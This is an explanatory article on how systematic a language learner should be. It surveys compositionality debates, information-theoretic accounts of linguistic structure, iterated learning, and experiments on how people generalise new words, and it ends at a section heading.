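# How systematic should a language learner be? Inductive biases, context and human generalisation

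## What are systematicity and contextual conditioning?

In the study of language and of machines that learn it, systematicity is the degree to which a word or grammatical rule makes the same contribution to meaning in every sentence where it occurs. Contextual conditioning is the opposite, variation in what a word contributes depending on the words around it. English has both. "All" means the same thing in "all dogs bark" and "all taxes rise", but "date" can mean a fruit or a day, and "kick the bucket" means to die. People learning English have to work out, mostly without being told, which words keep their meaning and which change with context.

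*Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell, 2020) describes a range of possible languages. At one end, each basic unit has exactly one meaning in all contexts. Even logics and programming languages only come close to this. At the other end, a word means something new and unrelated every time anybody uses it.

Neither extreme would work for people. If words changed their meaning at every use, nothing learnt from one sentence would help with the next, and a speaker could understand only sentences that someone had already explained. Natural languages don't give each word one fixed meaning either, although a language that did would be easy to learn. They are full of homophones (words that sound alike and differ in meaning), words with several related senses, such as "paper", and idioms. A learner who assumed that meanings were constant would take "he kicked the bucket" literally.

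Words also fall at different points on this range. Speakers keep adding new nouns, verbs and adjectives, which linguists call open-class words, but rarely add closed-class words such as "all", "some" and "not". Closed-class words vary very little in meaning across contexts, so an English speaker can tell that "All Jabberwocks flug, but some Jabberwocks don't flug" is a contradiction without knowing what a Jabberwock is or what "flug" means.

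In the same paper, Goodwin and colleagues wrote that people who want machines to learn and generalise as humans do should build systems with "inductive biases for the right degree of systematicity". They reasoned that a learner with enough memory and flexible enough ways of representing words can master languages that depend on context far more heavily than any human language does. Deep neural networks are such learners, and the ones in their experiments seemed too ready to let words like "all" and "some" vary. They did not quantify the right degree, and a single number would probably not be enough, because words like "all" and "date" behave so differently.

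### Inductive bias

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. Suppose a learner of an invented language has met three phrases: "mo cat" for two cats, "mo dog" for two dogs and "mo horse" for two horses. "Mo" might always mean two, or it might mean two before the name of an animal and "a heap of" before the name of a thing. Both rules fit all three examples, but "mo stone" means two stones if "mo" is constant and a heap of stones if its meaning depends on the noun. A learner who answers "two stones" is therefore relying on something other than the data.

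The constant rule will look like the only sensible one to most people because they are biased toward systematicity. This bias may come from the way a learner is built or from what it learnt earlier, and it can be strong or weak. Suppose the learner later hears "mo stone" and sees a heap, which breaks the constant rule. A learner with a strong bias will treat "stone" as a lone exception, while one with a weak bias will start to expect "mo" to change with every new noun. A bias toward systematicity, in the sense that Goodwin and colleagues had in mind, therefore governs both the learner's first guess and how far it abandons that guess after a counterexample.

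### Compositionality

It is easy to confuse systematicity with compositionality, the principle that the meanings of an expression's parts, and the way those parts combine, determine the meaning of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the usual formal version, due to the logician Richard Montague. Every rule of grammar F, which builds an expression out of smaller ones, has a partner rule G, which builds the meaning:

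m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ))

Here m(e) is the meaning of the expression e. To get the meaning of "Caesar conquered Gaul", we take the meanings of "Caesar" and "conquered Gaul" and apply the G for the rule that joins a subject to a verb phrase.

The equation allows a word to contribute different meanings in different contexts. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), mention in passing a possible English in which "brown" means brown before a noun and dead after "is". Such a language can satisfy the equation if each adjective's meaning has two slots, one for the rule that joins an adjective to a noun and one for the rule that joins it to "is". For "old" or "red", the two slots hold the same thing, while for "brown" they hold brown and dead. The meaning of every phrase then follows from its parts and their arrangement, so the language is compositional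 even though "brown" is unsystematic. As a result, "this is brown" no longer follows from "this is a brown cow".

Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved how little the bare principle demands. Take any assignment m of meanings to strings of words, however erratic. There is always another assignment μ such that, for all strings s and t,

μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s).

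The new semantics, μ, assigns each string a function as its meaning. Applying the function for s to the function for t yields the meaning of the two strings joined together, so μ is compositional. Applying the function for s to the string s returns the old meaning, so μ loses no information. Even a language whose sentences were given meanings at random could be made compositional this way. Zadrozny's remedy was to restrict which functions may serve as the meaning function. He called a semantics that meets such a restriction "systematic", a technical sense that has little to do with the one used here.

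The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because the new meanings can be very artificial. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of "pull strings", meaning to use one's influence. A clever theorist can construct a compositional analysis of the idiom, but that does not make it a true account of how the idiom works. Still, knowing that a language is compositional tells us almost nothing about how stable its words' meanings are across contexts.

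### Linked abilities

Fodor, a philosopher, and Pylyshyn, a psychologist, used the word "systematicity" in a different sense, to mean a link between abilities. They argued against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple units that pass activation to one another along weighted connections. Today's neural networks descend from these models.

1. A speaker's abilities come in bundles. A tourist can memorise the line in a phrase book for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position. Nobody knows how to say in English that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John.
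2. Structure inside sentences explains the bundles. If English permits a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase in that order, and if "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, then whoever has mastered the pattern gets both sentences at once. If sentences had no parts, understanding one would help with the other no more than understanding "rabbit" helps with "tree".
3. Thoughts come in bundles too. Nobody can think that John loves the girl and yet be unable to think that the girl loves John. So the mind's representations of these thoughts must also share parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that the same holds for animals, and that no creature can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle while being unable to learn the reverse.
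4. Connectionist networks have no such parts. That a network contains a unit for one thought implies nothing about its other units, so the theory leaves room for a "punctate" mind with seventy-four unrelated thoughts. Real minds are not like that. A network may be the hardware on which a mind runs, but a theory of thinking has to describe symbols with parts.

This sense of the word depends on the other one. A speaker can connect "John loves the girl" with "the girl loves John" only if "loves" means the same in both. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore added that, insofar as a language is systematic, a word must make "approximately the same semantic contribution to each expression in which it occurs". They called this the principle of compositionality, although it is a stronger requirement than the equation above. Idioms support their claim. Knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding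 the idiom "the man kicked the bucket", which has no link to "the man kicked over the bucket".

Either property can nevertheless occur without the other. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, consider a language with four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where R can be read as "sees", a as Ann and b as Bill. If a rule is added that only a may come first, the remaining sentences are aRa and aRb. Every symbol in them still contributes consistently, but a speaker who can say that Ann sees Bill cannot say that Bill sees Ann. Conversely, a speaker who has memorised all four sentences as unanalysed wholes has the full set of abilities, even though no word contributes anything to any of them. Below, "systematicity" always means consistency of contribution, and "linked abilities" refers to Fodor and Pylyshyn's property.

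How far linked abilities extend is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who understand "within an hour" and "without a watch" do not obviously understand "within a watch". The systematicity claim needs an independent account of which words belong to the same category and so should be interchangeable.

### Smolensky's reply

Among the connectionists who answered, Paul Smolensky conceded the most. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, he rejected the conclusion but accepted that linked abilities, which a symbolic system produces almost automatically, take ingenuity to produce in a network. He proposed the tensor product representation, which his paper *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* presented as a general way for a network to bind a role to whatever fills it.

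Networks represent things as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Suppose the role of lover is (1, 0), the role of beloved is (0, 1), John is (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1). The network binds a role to a filler by multiplying every number in the role's vector by every number in the filler's, which gives a grid of products. John as lover gives a grid with the rows (1, 2) and (0, 0), and Mary as beloved gives one with the rows (0, 0) and (3, 1). The sum of the two grids, with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), represents John loving Mary. Mary loving John has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). Both representations use the same vector for John, and multiplying either grid by a role's vector recovers who fills that role. Other choices of role vector spread the information over the whole grid, so that no single unit stands for John or for the lover, but the fillers can still be recovered as long as the role vectors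 are linearly independent.

So a network can have something like parts, but Smolensky was less willing to grant that those parts mean the same thing in every context. In a passage that Fodor and Pylyshyn quote, he observed that we would get quite different representations of "coffee" by comparing a can with and without coffee, a tree with and without coffee, or a man with and without coffee. On this view, a word's meanings in different contexts have a family resemblance but no common core.

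Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with an inference: turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid because "slower than" names the same relation throughout. If it named two similar relations, the conclusion would not follow. This is so even if both relations are transitive, meaning that if A is related to B and B to C, then A is related to C. "Furrier than" is also transitive, but it does not follow from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris" that turtles are slower than Ferraris. The reply is strongest for words that determine the form of an inference, such as "slower than", "all" and "not". It has less force for "coffee", because the plant and the drink support different inferences anyway, so a hearer loses little by adjusting the word's meaning to its context.

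Other critics attacked the argument's structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that a network can implement a symbolic system. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that their case against networks rests on features which those implementations share, so if it worked, it would show that even those networks lack linked abilities. Robert Hadley objected that linked abilities are not inevitable in symbolic systems either, because a programmer can build one without them, as in the language where only *a* may come first. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply to Hadley that such a system needs an extra rule. A symbolic system has linked abilities unless somebody complicates it, whereas a network has them only if somebody, or some training process, arranges it.

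### Behaving systematically and having to

Goodale and Mascarenhas use their four-sentence language to separate two questions that later work has often confused. The most economical way to store such a language is probably a lookup table that lists the four sentences with their meanings. A mind with this table would behave correctly. But suppose that every mind of a certain kind has all four sentences, and never just three. An analysis into a, b and R explains this, but the table does not, because a table with three lines is as good as one with four. On their reading, Fodor and Pylyshyn asked what would explain why minds with such gaps do not exist, and never denied that a network could behave correctly. Goodale and Mascarenhas use this distinction to argue against recent claims that a specially trained network has met the challenge.

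Behaviour can still reveal a good deal about what produces it. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans about a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and a rule for combining them, while another has memorised a hundred separate facts, one for each sentence. No test on those hundred sentences can tell the two speakers apart. Evans suggested introducing a new name in a single sentence, say "Zed is tall", and seeing whether the speaker now understands "Zed is old". Only the speaker who knows the rule would understand it.

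Nearly all the experiments on people and machines teach a word in a few settings, then test it in others. They measure behaviour, which is mostly what matters when asking how systematic a learner should be. But they cannot by themselves show that a learner had to end up behaving as it did.

### Local and global composition

Composition is local when a phrase's meaning depends only on its own parts, and global when it also depends on the rest of the sentence. Arithmetic is local because (3 + 5) equals 8 in any formula. *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language* (Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes, 2021) gives a contrasting example, "these dates are perfect for our dish/wedding". The dates are fruit if the sentence ends in "dish" and days if it ends in "wedding", so a learner can't tell which is meant from the words "these dates" alone.

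A learner that composed only locally would fail on homonyms like this one and on idioms. It would also have trouble with sentences such as "every human likes a cat", which may be about one universally popular cat or about a different cat for each person. Purely global composition has the opposite defect. If any word in a sentence may alter any phrase, then a familiar phrase is no guide to a new sentence, and the main advantage of building meanings out of parts is gone. Dankers and colleagues, who study machine translation, put the demand in practical terms. The translation of "the girl" ought to stay the same whatever verb phrase follows it, while the translation of "dates" has to wait for the context. (Philosophers also use "global" more narrowly, for the view that the inner structure of a phrase's own parts can affect its meaning. The rest of the sentence does not come into that.)

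Many semanticists would say that "dates" is no exception to local composition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how they treat "I saw a crane pick up a steel beam". On their account, the sentence has two representations, one with a bird and one with a machine. Each is composed in the ordinary way, and the hearer uses knowledge of the world to select the likelier one. English then has two words "crane", each with a stable meaning. This keeps the theory of meaning simple, but the learner still has to use "steel beam" to tell which "crane" is meant.

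Neural networks do the same with vectors. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, starts by giving each word (or piece of a word) a vector that is the same wherever the word occurs. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which computes three further vectors for every position in the sentence: a query, which describes the information wanted there; a key, which describes the information on offer; and a value, which holds the information itself. The network multiplies each query with each key to score how well they match, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and updates each position with the weighted average of the values. In a translation system that reads the whole sentence at once, the vector for "dates" can therefore take in information from "wedding", and after a few layers it differs from the vector for "dates" in the sentence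 about the dish. (Models that predict the next word use only the preceding text at each position, so they combine the two clues at "wedding" or later.) As Russin and colleagues explain, training, rather than the designers, determines what the queries and keys pick out. The same mechanism can shift the vector for "all" as easily as the vector for "dates", and nothing in the design marks either word as one that should keep its meaning.

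## How much does meaning depend on context in natural language?

English has several kinds of context dependence between words like "all", whose meaning hardly varies, and idioms like "kick the bucket". Some of these kinds are harder for a learner than others.

### From "every" to "kick the bucket"

"Every A is a B" is true when no A fails to be a B, whatever A and B are. "Not" makes a true sentence false and a false one true. Context affects which things are under discussion. For example, "everyone had left by midnight" is about the guests at a party, not everyone alive. But "every" still expresses the same relation, here between the guests and the leaving. This constancy has made such words easier to study. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, credit formal semantics with successes on quantifiers (words like "every" and "some") and conditionals, and remark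 that content words proved harder to formalise than logical operators.

Ordinary nouns and descriptive adjectives have a stable core meaning, but their exact meaning can vary somewhat with context. "Dog" refers to the same animals in nearly every sentence. Yet even the meaning of "the ball is round" can change, as in an example from the philosopher Charles Travis that Salje (2018) recounts in *Talking our way to systematicity*. The sentence is true as an answer to a novice who asks what shape of ball squash players use, but false as an answer to someone who asks what shape a squash ball takes on the rebound, when it is briefly an ovoid. The relevant context here is the conversation, so the other words in the sentence can't determine which meaning applies.

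Polysemous words have several related senses. "Chicken" can mean a bird or its meat, and "newspaper" can mean a printed copy or the company that publishes it. Many of these shifts follow a pattern, so a person who knows that "chicken" and "lamb" each name both an animal and a food will understand "we had ostrich" the first time they hear it. Other shifts are isolated. For example, part of a river is called its "mouth", but no part is called its "chin". Lenci (2023), in *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis*, takes this flexibility as evidence against the idea that a word has the same meaning in every sentence. On Lenci's view, neighbouring words constantly change a word's sense, people can coin and understand any number of new senses, and natural language is "at most quasi-compositional".

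Adjectives depend on their nouns to different degrees. A red car is both red and a car. "Good" gets most of its content from the noun, since a good knife cuts well, a good teacher teaches well, and the two need have nothing else in common. "Fake" can even negate the noun, since a fake gun is not a gun. Still, people can apply both words to new nouns. People who are told that a "zorp" is a tool for opening oysters will know what a good zorp does and that a fake one probably doesn't do it. A semanticist can therefore give "good" one constant meaning, a function that takes the meaning of a noun and returns a suitable standard. A learner has to master this function only once, even though the effect of "good" varies with context.

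A learner must memorise each meaning of a homonym separately, because knowing one doesn't help to work out the other. Lenci's example is "bat", which means an animal in a sentence about one flying around a room and a stick in a sentence about somebody hitting a ball with one. Once the learner has memorised both meanings, each behaves much like the meaning of any other noun.

A learner has to memorise the meaning of an idiom as a whole phrase. Some idioms still divide into meaningful parts. In "spill the beans", "spill" corresponds to revealing and "the beans" to the secret, so we can say that somebody spilled only some of the beans. "Kick the bucket", meaning "die", does not divide in this way. Most idioms can also be read literally, so a listener may need the rest of the sentence or story to tell which meaning is intended.

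### Putting a number on it

Nobody seems to have established what share of ordinary speech is strictly compositional. Lenci based the label "quasi-compositional" on examples rather than a count. Any count would depend heavily on the analyst's choices. For example, "crane" is an exception if the analyst treats it as one word with two meanings, but not if they treat it as two words that sound alike. If the analyst allowed meanings as artificial as those in Zadrozny's proof, the share would be 100%.

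A simple measure of context dependence can still make the idea more concrete. It is only an illustration, and nobody has used it here to measure English. Take the information that the context C adds about the meaning M of a word W:

I(M; C | W) = H(M | W) − H(M | W, C)

H(M | W) is the average uncertainty about the meaning for a listener who hears only the word. H(M | W, C) is the average uncertainty when the listener also knows the context. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. For a word with two senses that have probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, the uncertainty without context is ¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4, or about 0.81 bits.

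| Invented word | Without context | With context | Context adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One meaning | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Two senses at 3/4 and 1/4, always settled by context | 0.81 bits | 0 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Two equally likely senses, of which context makes one nine times likelier than the other | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Eight equally likely senses, always settled by context | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |

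Averaging over the words of a text would give a single figure for the language, but it wouldn't show how unevenly the variation is spread across words. Suppose half the words in a text have one meaning and the other half resemble the second row of the table. The average is about 0.41 bits per word, the same as in a text where every word varies by that amount. A learner ought to treat these two languages very differently. English is more like the first, with its variation concentrated in particular words.

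The measure also depends on how finely a dictionary divides senses, and it ignores whether the variation follows a rule. If each standard that "good" can set counts as a separate sense, "good" scores far higher than "bat", even though a learner has more to memorise for "bat". For a learner, the number of separate facts to memorise may matter more than the number of bits.

### Predictive information

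Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, imagine a language in which the single form "vek" means "a cat with a dog" and no part of it corresponds to either animal. Brevity would not rule out such a language, since Huffman codes, which make messages as short as possible on average, also have no systematic structure. So Futrell and Hahn looked for a different pressure that might explain why people use separate words for the cat and the dog.

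They treat a language L as a function from meanings to strings of symbols, and call it systematic if

L(m₁ × m₂) = L(m₁) · L(m₂)

where × joins two parts of a meaning and · joins two strings. In other words, a given part of a meaning gets the same piece of string whatever else the speaker is expressing. This is systematicity seen from the speaker's side.

The proposed pressure comes from memory. People produce and understand speech as a sequence, they find predictable sequences easier, and they can keep only a limited amount of the past in mind while predicting what comes next. Predictive information, E, is the amount of information about the past that a predictor must use to predict the future as well as possible:

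E = I(past : future) = Σₙ (hₙ − h)

Here hₙ is the average uncertainty about a symbol given the previous n − 1 symbols, and h is the uncertainty that remains given the entire past. If the last few symbols predict the next one almost as well as the entire past does, hₙ falls to h quickly and E is small.

A language with four meanings shows why this favours systematicity. Suppose people talk about dogs three times as often as cats and about black animals three times as often as white ones, and that colour and species are independent.

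| Meaning | Probability | Systematic code | Altered code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black dog | 9/16 | ac | ac |
| White dog | 3/16 | ad | ad |
| Black cat | 3/16 | bc | bd |
| White cat | 1/16 | bd | bc |

In the systematic code, "c" always means black. The altered code swaps the strings for the two cats, so "c" means black after "a" and white after "b". This is a small example of contextual conditioning, and it makes the second letter harder to predict without remembering the first. In the systematic code, "c" comes second three times out of four, whether the first letter is "a" or "b". In the altered code, it follows "a" three times out of four but "b" only once in four.

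The mutual information between the letters is H(X₁) + H(X₂) − H(X₁, X₂). For the systematic code this is 0.81 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0 bits, and for the altered code it is 0.81 + 0.95 − 1.62 = 0.14 bits. *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing* proves in its supplement that, among unambiguous two-letter codes like these, predictive information is lowest in those whose letters have the least mutual information. Predictive information rises by only a third of 0.14 bits, from about 1.58 to 1.63, because it is an average over three positions (the two letters and the gap after them).

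The advantage depends on the probabilities. If dogs were as common as cats, and black animals as common as white ones, all four meanings would have a probability of 1/4 and the altered code would be just as good. This pressure can favour a systematic language only if some things are more common than others.

It can also favour fusing features that tend to occur together. In one of Futrell and Hahn's examples, two coins tied together land heads-heads with probability 5/9, tails-tails with probability 2/9, and in each of the mixed ways with probability 1/9. If each coin has its own letter, the letters share 0.18 bits, because one result helps predict the other. If the first letter instead gives the first coin's result and the second records only whether the coins match, the letters share just 0.02 bits by the same calculation. Nobody can work out the second coin's result from the second letter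 alone, so the two letters function as a single word for a pair of results.

On this account, "cat" is like the letters for the tied coins. Fur, whiskers and a cat's body nearly always come together, so English expresses them in one word whose individual sounds mean nothing. The number of cats is largely independent of what cats are like, and English marks it with a separate ending, "-s". Futrell and Hahn checked this with people's ratings of how strongly English words involve the senses and parts of the body. The rated features were highly correlated with one another and relatively uncorrelated with whether the noun was plural. The account also explains why no language has a word like their invented "gol", which means a cat's head together with a dog's head. A language with "gol" for the heads and "nar" for the bodies could be perfectly systematic, but it would group a cat's head with a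 dog's head instead of with the cat's body, which it nearly always appears with.

They also tested whether real languages have lower predictive information than altered versions of themselves. For noun endings in five languages, they made 10,000 random reassignments of the existing endings to grammatical meanings. In Arabic, Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish, at most about one reassignment in a thousand had lower predictive information than the real system. In Latin, about 13 in a hundred did. Latin is also the least systematic of the five, since a single ending often expresses both case and number. In a similar test on adjectives and nouns in 12 languages, the real pairings had lower predictive information than a large majority of the reassignments in every language.

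Futrell and Hahn's results on word order are less consistent. Across languages, the more common orders for phrases like "the five green cars" tend to have lower predictive information. Saarland University (2025) gives "green five the cars" as an example of an order that disrupts a listener's predictions. The correlation was −0.69 when Futrell and Hahn took word frequencies from a German corpus, but −0.32 with a Czech corpus and −0.06 with a Latin one. They attribute the weaker correlations to the rarity of determiners in the Czech corpus and the odd mixture of texts in the Latin one.

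These results show that languages do better than random alternatives, but not that they are as good as possible or that a limit on memory caused their advantage. Futrell and Hahn leave open how languages came to have this structure. Their theory explains why the parts of "black cats" make steady contributions to meaning and why the parts of "cat" make none. It might extend to idioms, which express one idea with a fixed group of words. But because it assumes that every form has exactly one meaning and every meaning one form, it does not explain why "bat" has two meanings in English.

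Other theories of efficient communication allow for ambiguity. In the information bottleneck model, a language has to balance simplicity for the speaker against accuracy for the listener. Using one form for several meanings makes the language simpler but the listener less accurate. If context nearly always settles which meaning is intended, little accuracy is lost, which may be why homonyms are tolerable. However, *Systematicity between Forms and Meanings across Languages Supports Efficient Communication* (2026) points out that the model treats each form as an unanalysable unit, so it counts a language as simpler when two meanings share a whole form, but not when their forms share only an ending. The paper adds a neural network that learns the forms letter by letter, and uses it to measure how much their shared parts simplify the system.

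### Passing a language on

A different explanation starts from the fact that everyone learns a language from people who also had to learn it. Futrell and Hahn trace this account to work by Simon Kirby and colleagues, among others. Learners hear only some of what their language can express and must generalise to produce forms for the rest. Whatever they cannot work out from what they hear is lost or changes. This process, in which each learner's output becomes the next learner's input, is called iterated learning.

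Rough arithmetic shows how strong the effect could be. A language for describing ten animals in ten colours has 100 meanings to express, and each learner might hear 50 descriptions chosen at random. If every combination has its own unrelated word, a learner has about a 40% chance of hearing the word for a green horse, and the chance that ten learners in a row all hear it is about one in 11,000. A more systematic language has one word for "green" that works with every animal. Because that word appears in descriptions of ten different animals, each learner has a 99.5% chance of hearing it, and it has about a 95% chance of lasting through all ten learners.

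*Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* tested the role of memory in this idea in the laboratory. In that 2017 experiment, each participant studied a set of sequences and later tried to recall them, and their recollections became the next participant's training material. The sequences developed language-like statistical properties, although the task involved neither language nor communication. The experiment is evidence that imperfect memory leads people to reuse parts, but because the sequences had no meanings, it does not show that those parts acquire stable meanings.

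Transmission cannot be the whole explanation, because the easiest language to pass on would have one word for everything. Speakers must also need to be understood. Futrell and Hahn add that the need to generalise explains why languages are systematic at all, but not why they divide up meanings the way they do. Learners could generalise with "gol" and "nar" as well, unless something makes that division unnatural to them. The two accounts are compatible, though. Futrell and Hahn suggest that memory limits during learning might be one way languages come to have low predictive information.

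### Why exceptions are often common words

The same arithmetic implies that exceptions should last longer if they are used often. An unrelated word for a green horse could easily be lost because people seldom mention green horses. If a tenth of all descriptions were of green horses, a learner who heard 50 descriptions would have a 99.5% chance of hearing the word, and it would be as likely to survive as "green". This fits English, where irregular forms are more common among frequent words, such as "went", "was" and "had", which are all exceptions to the rule of adding "-ed".

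Wu, Cotterell and O'Donnell (2019), in *Morphological Irregularity Correlates with Frequency*, checked whether this holds across languages. First they needed a measure of irregularity that didn't depend on a linguist's list of rules. They trained a neural network on the word forms of a language with every form of one verb or noun left out, then measured the probability p that it assigned to the correct form of the missing word. The irregularity of the form w is

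ι(w) = −log [p / (1 − p)]

In practice, a tenth of the words were left out at a time, to reduce the amount of training. If the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, the score is 0. With natural logarithms, a form with a probability of 0.9 scores about −2.2, and one with a probability of 0.01 scores about 4.6. Adult speakers fully expect "went", but a learner who had never met any form of "go" except the infinitive would not, so "went" gets a high score. On English past tenses, the scores agreed fairly well with experts' labels, with rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.56 on two datasets.

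They began with 28 languages and dropped seven in which the network got fewer than three-quarters of the forms right, since it had probably failed to learn the regular patterns in those languages. Of the remaining 21, Portuguese was the most regular, with the correct form on average about 25,000 times as likely as all the alternatives together. Hebrew was the least regular, with the correct form on average about 16 times as likely.

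Wu and colleagues found that frequent forms tended to be more irregular, but only slightly. The association was more than twice as strong when they compared whole words instead of single forms, adding up the frequencies of all the forms of a verb and averaging their irregularity. Their explanation is that a rare form can "free-ride" on more common forms of the same word. The link between frequency and irregularity is disputed. The linguist Charles Yang's theory of how children decide whether a rule is productive assumes that irregular forms are spread evenly across frequencies. The results count against that assumption, although the correlation is weak enough that many common words are regular and some rare ones are irregular.

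Wu and colleagues studied the forms of words, not their meanings, so their findings don't show that idioms or homonyms follow the same pattern. The findings do suggest that a learner of word forms should expect rare words to obey the rule and be readier to accept exceptions among common ones.

### Johnson's doubt

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it obvious that speakers of natural languages have linked abilities. Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, argued that this claim is false or empty. He first made it precise by taking it to mean that if two words belong to the same grammatical kind, whatever combines with one to make a sentence must also combine with the other.

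English often breaks this rule. "Put" and "stow" are both transitive verbs, but we can say "John stowed his gear" and not "John put his gear". "Each" and "every" are both quantifiers, but we can say "almost every apple" and not "almost each apple". "Alice showed Martha the book" is grammatical, but "Alice described Martha the book" is not. Johnson attributes this contrast to sound, with verbs in that construction roughly needing stress on the first syllable. Names and pronouns are both singular terms, but we can say "the two Marys" and not "the two shes".

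Johnson argues that finer categories don't save the claim that language is systematic. The proposal is that if "put" and "stow" behave differently, they must belong to different kinds, and language is systematic within each kind. But some verbs share only part of their behaviour. "Mary boiled the meat" has the counterpart "the meat boiled", but "Mary boiled" does not mean that she boiled something. "Eat" is the reverse, since "Mary ate" is fine and "the meat ate" is not. "Cook" allows both. Giving each verb its own kind doesn't explain why "cook" resembles "boil" in one respect and "eat" in another. Linguists explain the resemblances with two overlapping kinds, verbs of causing a change and verbs that can drop their object, and "cook" belongs to both. Words therefore don't sort into the separate kinds that the claim requires. If "same kind" instead means "belonging to all the same kinds",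 the claim becomes a tautology, because those kinds already include everything that determines where a word can go.

The best reply is to rely on a weaker notion of understanding. Salje distinguishes a strong notion, on which a person must grasp what each word contributes to the conditions under which a sentence is true, from a weak one, on which they need only know what the words mean and combine them in a way that respects their grammatical functions. In the weak sense, a speaker who knows the words in two sentences can understand any grammatically legitimate recombination of them, even a nonsensical one, and it is hard to see how speakers of any language could lack such linked abilities. Salje nevertheless calls Johnson's challenge serious and sets it aside instead of answering it. In another defence, *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) aims to explain systematicity clearly enough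 to show that thought, at least, is systematic.

Salje's version avoids the counterexamples because "John put his gear" does not respect the function of "put", which requires a place. Johnson could object that this merely restates the exceptions, but the restriction has content if the speaker learns it once for each word. Somebody who knows that "put" needs a place and understands "John put his gear down" can also understand "Mary put her coat down", whereas a phrase-book speaker cannot. This claim is more modest than Fodor and Pylyshyn's, but it still describes an ability that native speakers have and that memorised sentences would not provide.

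Lenci cites Johnson and argues that full systematicity is the wrong standard for neural networks, since human language is full of partial patterns. Johnson's examples support this where they concern which words can go together. They are weaker evidence about whether a word contributes the same meaning in different sentences, because most of them show limits on where a word can occur, not changes in what it means. "Put" means much the same in every sentence that allows it, whereas "date" can occur wherever a countable noun can, but its meaning varies with the sentence.

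## How do people generalise new words and rules from a few examples?

Adults already know that "all" keeps its meaning across contexts and "date" does not, so their use of English can't show what they would assume about a new word. Psychologists therefore invent tiny languages, teach people each word with one or two examples, and then ask them to interpret new combinations.

### Seven words and fourteen examples

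Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, taught adults a language whose sentences stand for rows of coloured circles. They recruited 30 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded five who failed checks of attention. Four of the seven words named colours. The other three were functions, which did something to the colours around them. Each participant got a different pairing of words with meanings, of which this is one:

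| Word | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug, zup | Names a colour | "dax": red |
| fep | Repeats the colour before it three times | "dax fep": red red red |
| blicket | Puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it | "wif blicket dax": green red green |
| kiki | Swaps whatever stands on either side of it | "dax kiki lug": blue red |

Participants studied the four colour words, two uses of each function word and four longer instructions. These examples stayed on the screen during the test. One colour word, "zup", appeared in the examples only by itself, but every test instruction contained it.

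Suppose "zup" is yellow and the instruction is "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep". A participant who has seen that "wif blicket dax" is green red green, and that "lug blicket wif" is blue green blue, can infer that "zup blicket wif" is yellow green yellow. "Dax fep" is red red red. The longer examples show that "kiki" acts last, on everything to either side of it, so the second group goes in front of the first, giving red red red yellow green yellow. One typical mistake is to leave the groups in the order of the words, which gives yellow green yellow red red red. Another is to translate word by word, as though "blicket", "kiki" and "fep" were colours too, which puts yellow, green and red circles in first, third and fifth place and arbitrary colours in the other three.

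As with "mo stone", the examples don't establish the rule, since "blicket" might do something quite different next to "zup". Most people assumed that it would do the same thing. In the three stages that each taught a single function, participants got 84.3% of the test instructions exactly right. They got 76.0% right when the instructions combined functions, and 72.5% on those with six words, although no example had more than five. Guessing can't explain this, because with six colours to choose from, a random answer of just two circles would be right once in 36 tries. The reported scores somewhat overstate people's accuracy, because Lake and colleagues left out a participant's answers at any stage where that person had failed to reproduce the examples. With no exclusions, accuracy was 72.0%.

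In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported that 25 participants studied fourteen examples and then answered ten test instructions with 80.7% accuracy. They mainly aimed to train a network to imitate these answers. The numbers of people recruited and excluded, the accuracy on long instructions and the breakdown of errors are the same as in the 2019 paper. This is almost certainly the same experiment with its stages pooled, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

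Word-by-word translation made up 24.4% of all errors. Among errors on instructions with "kiki", 23.3% kept the original order. A learner could make either mistake while giving each word the same meaning in every context. Someone who always keeps the order, for example, has given "kiki" a constant but wrong meaning, roughly "and then". These people seem to have treated meanings as stable but expected them to be too simple. But more than half of the errors fitted neither pattern, so some of them may have been unsystematic.

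### Three biases

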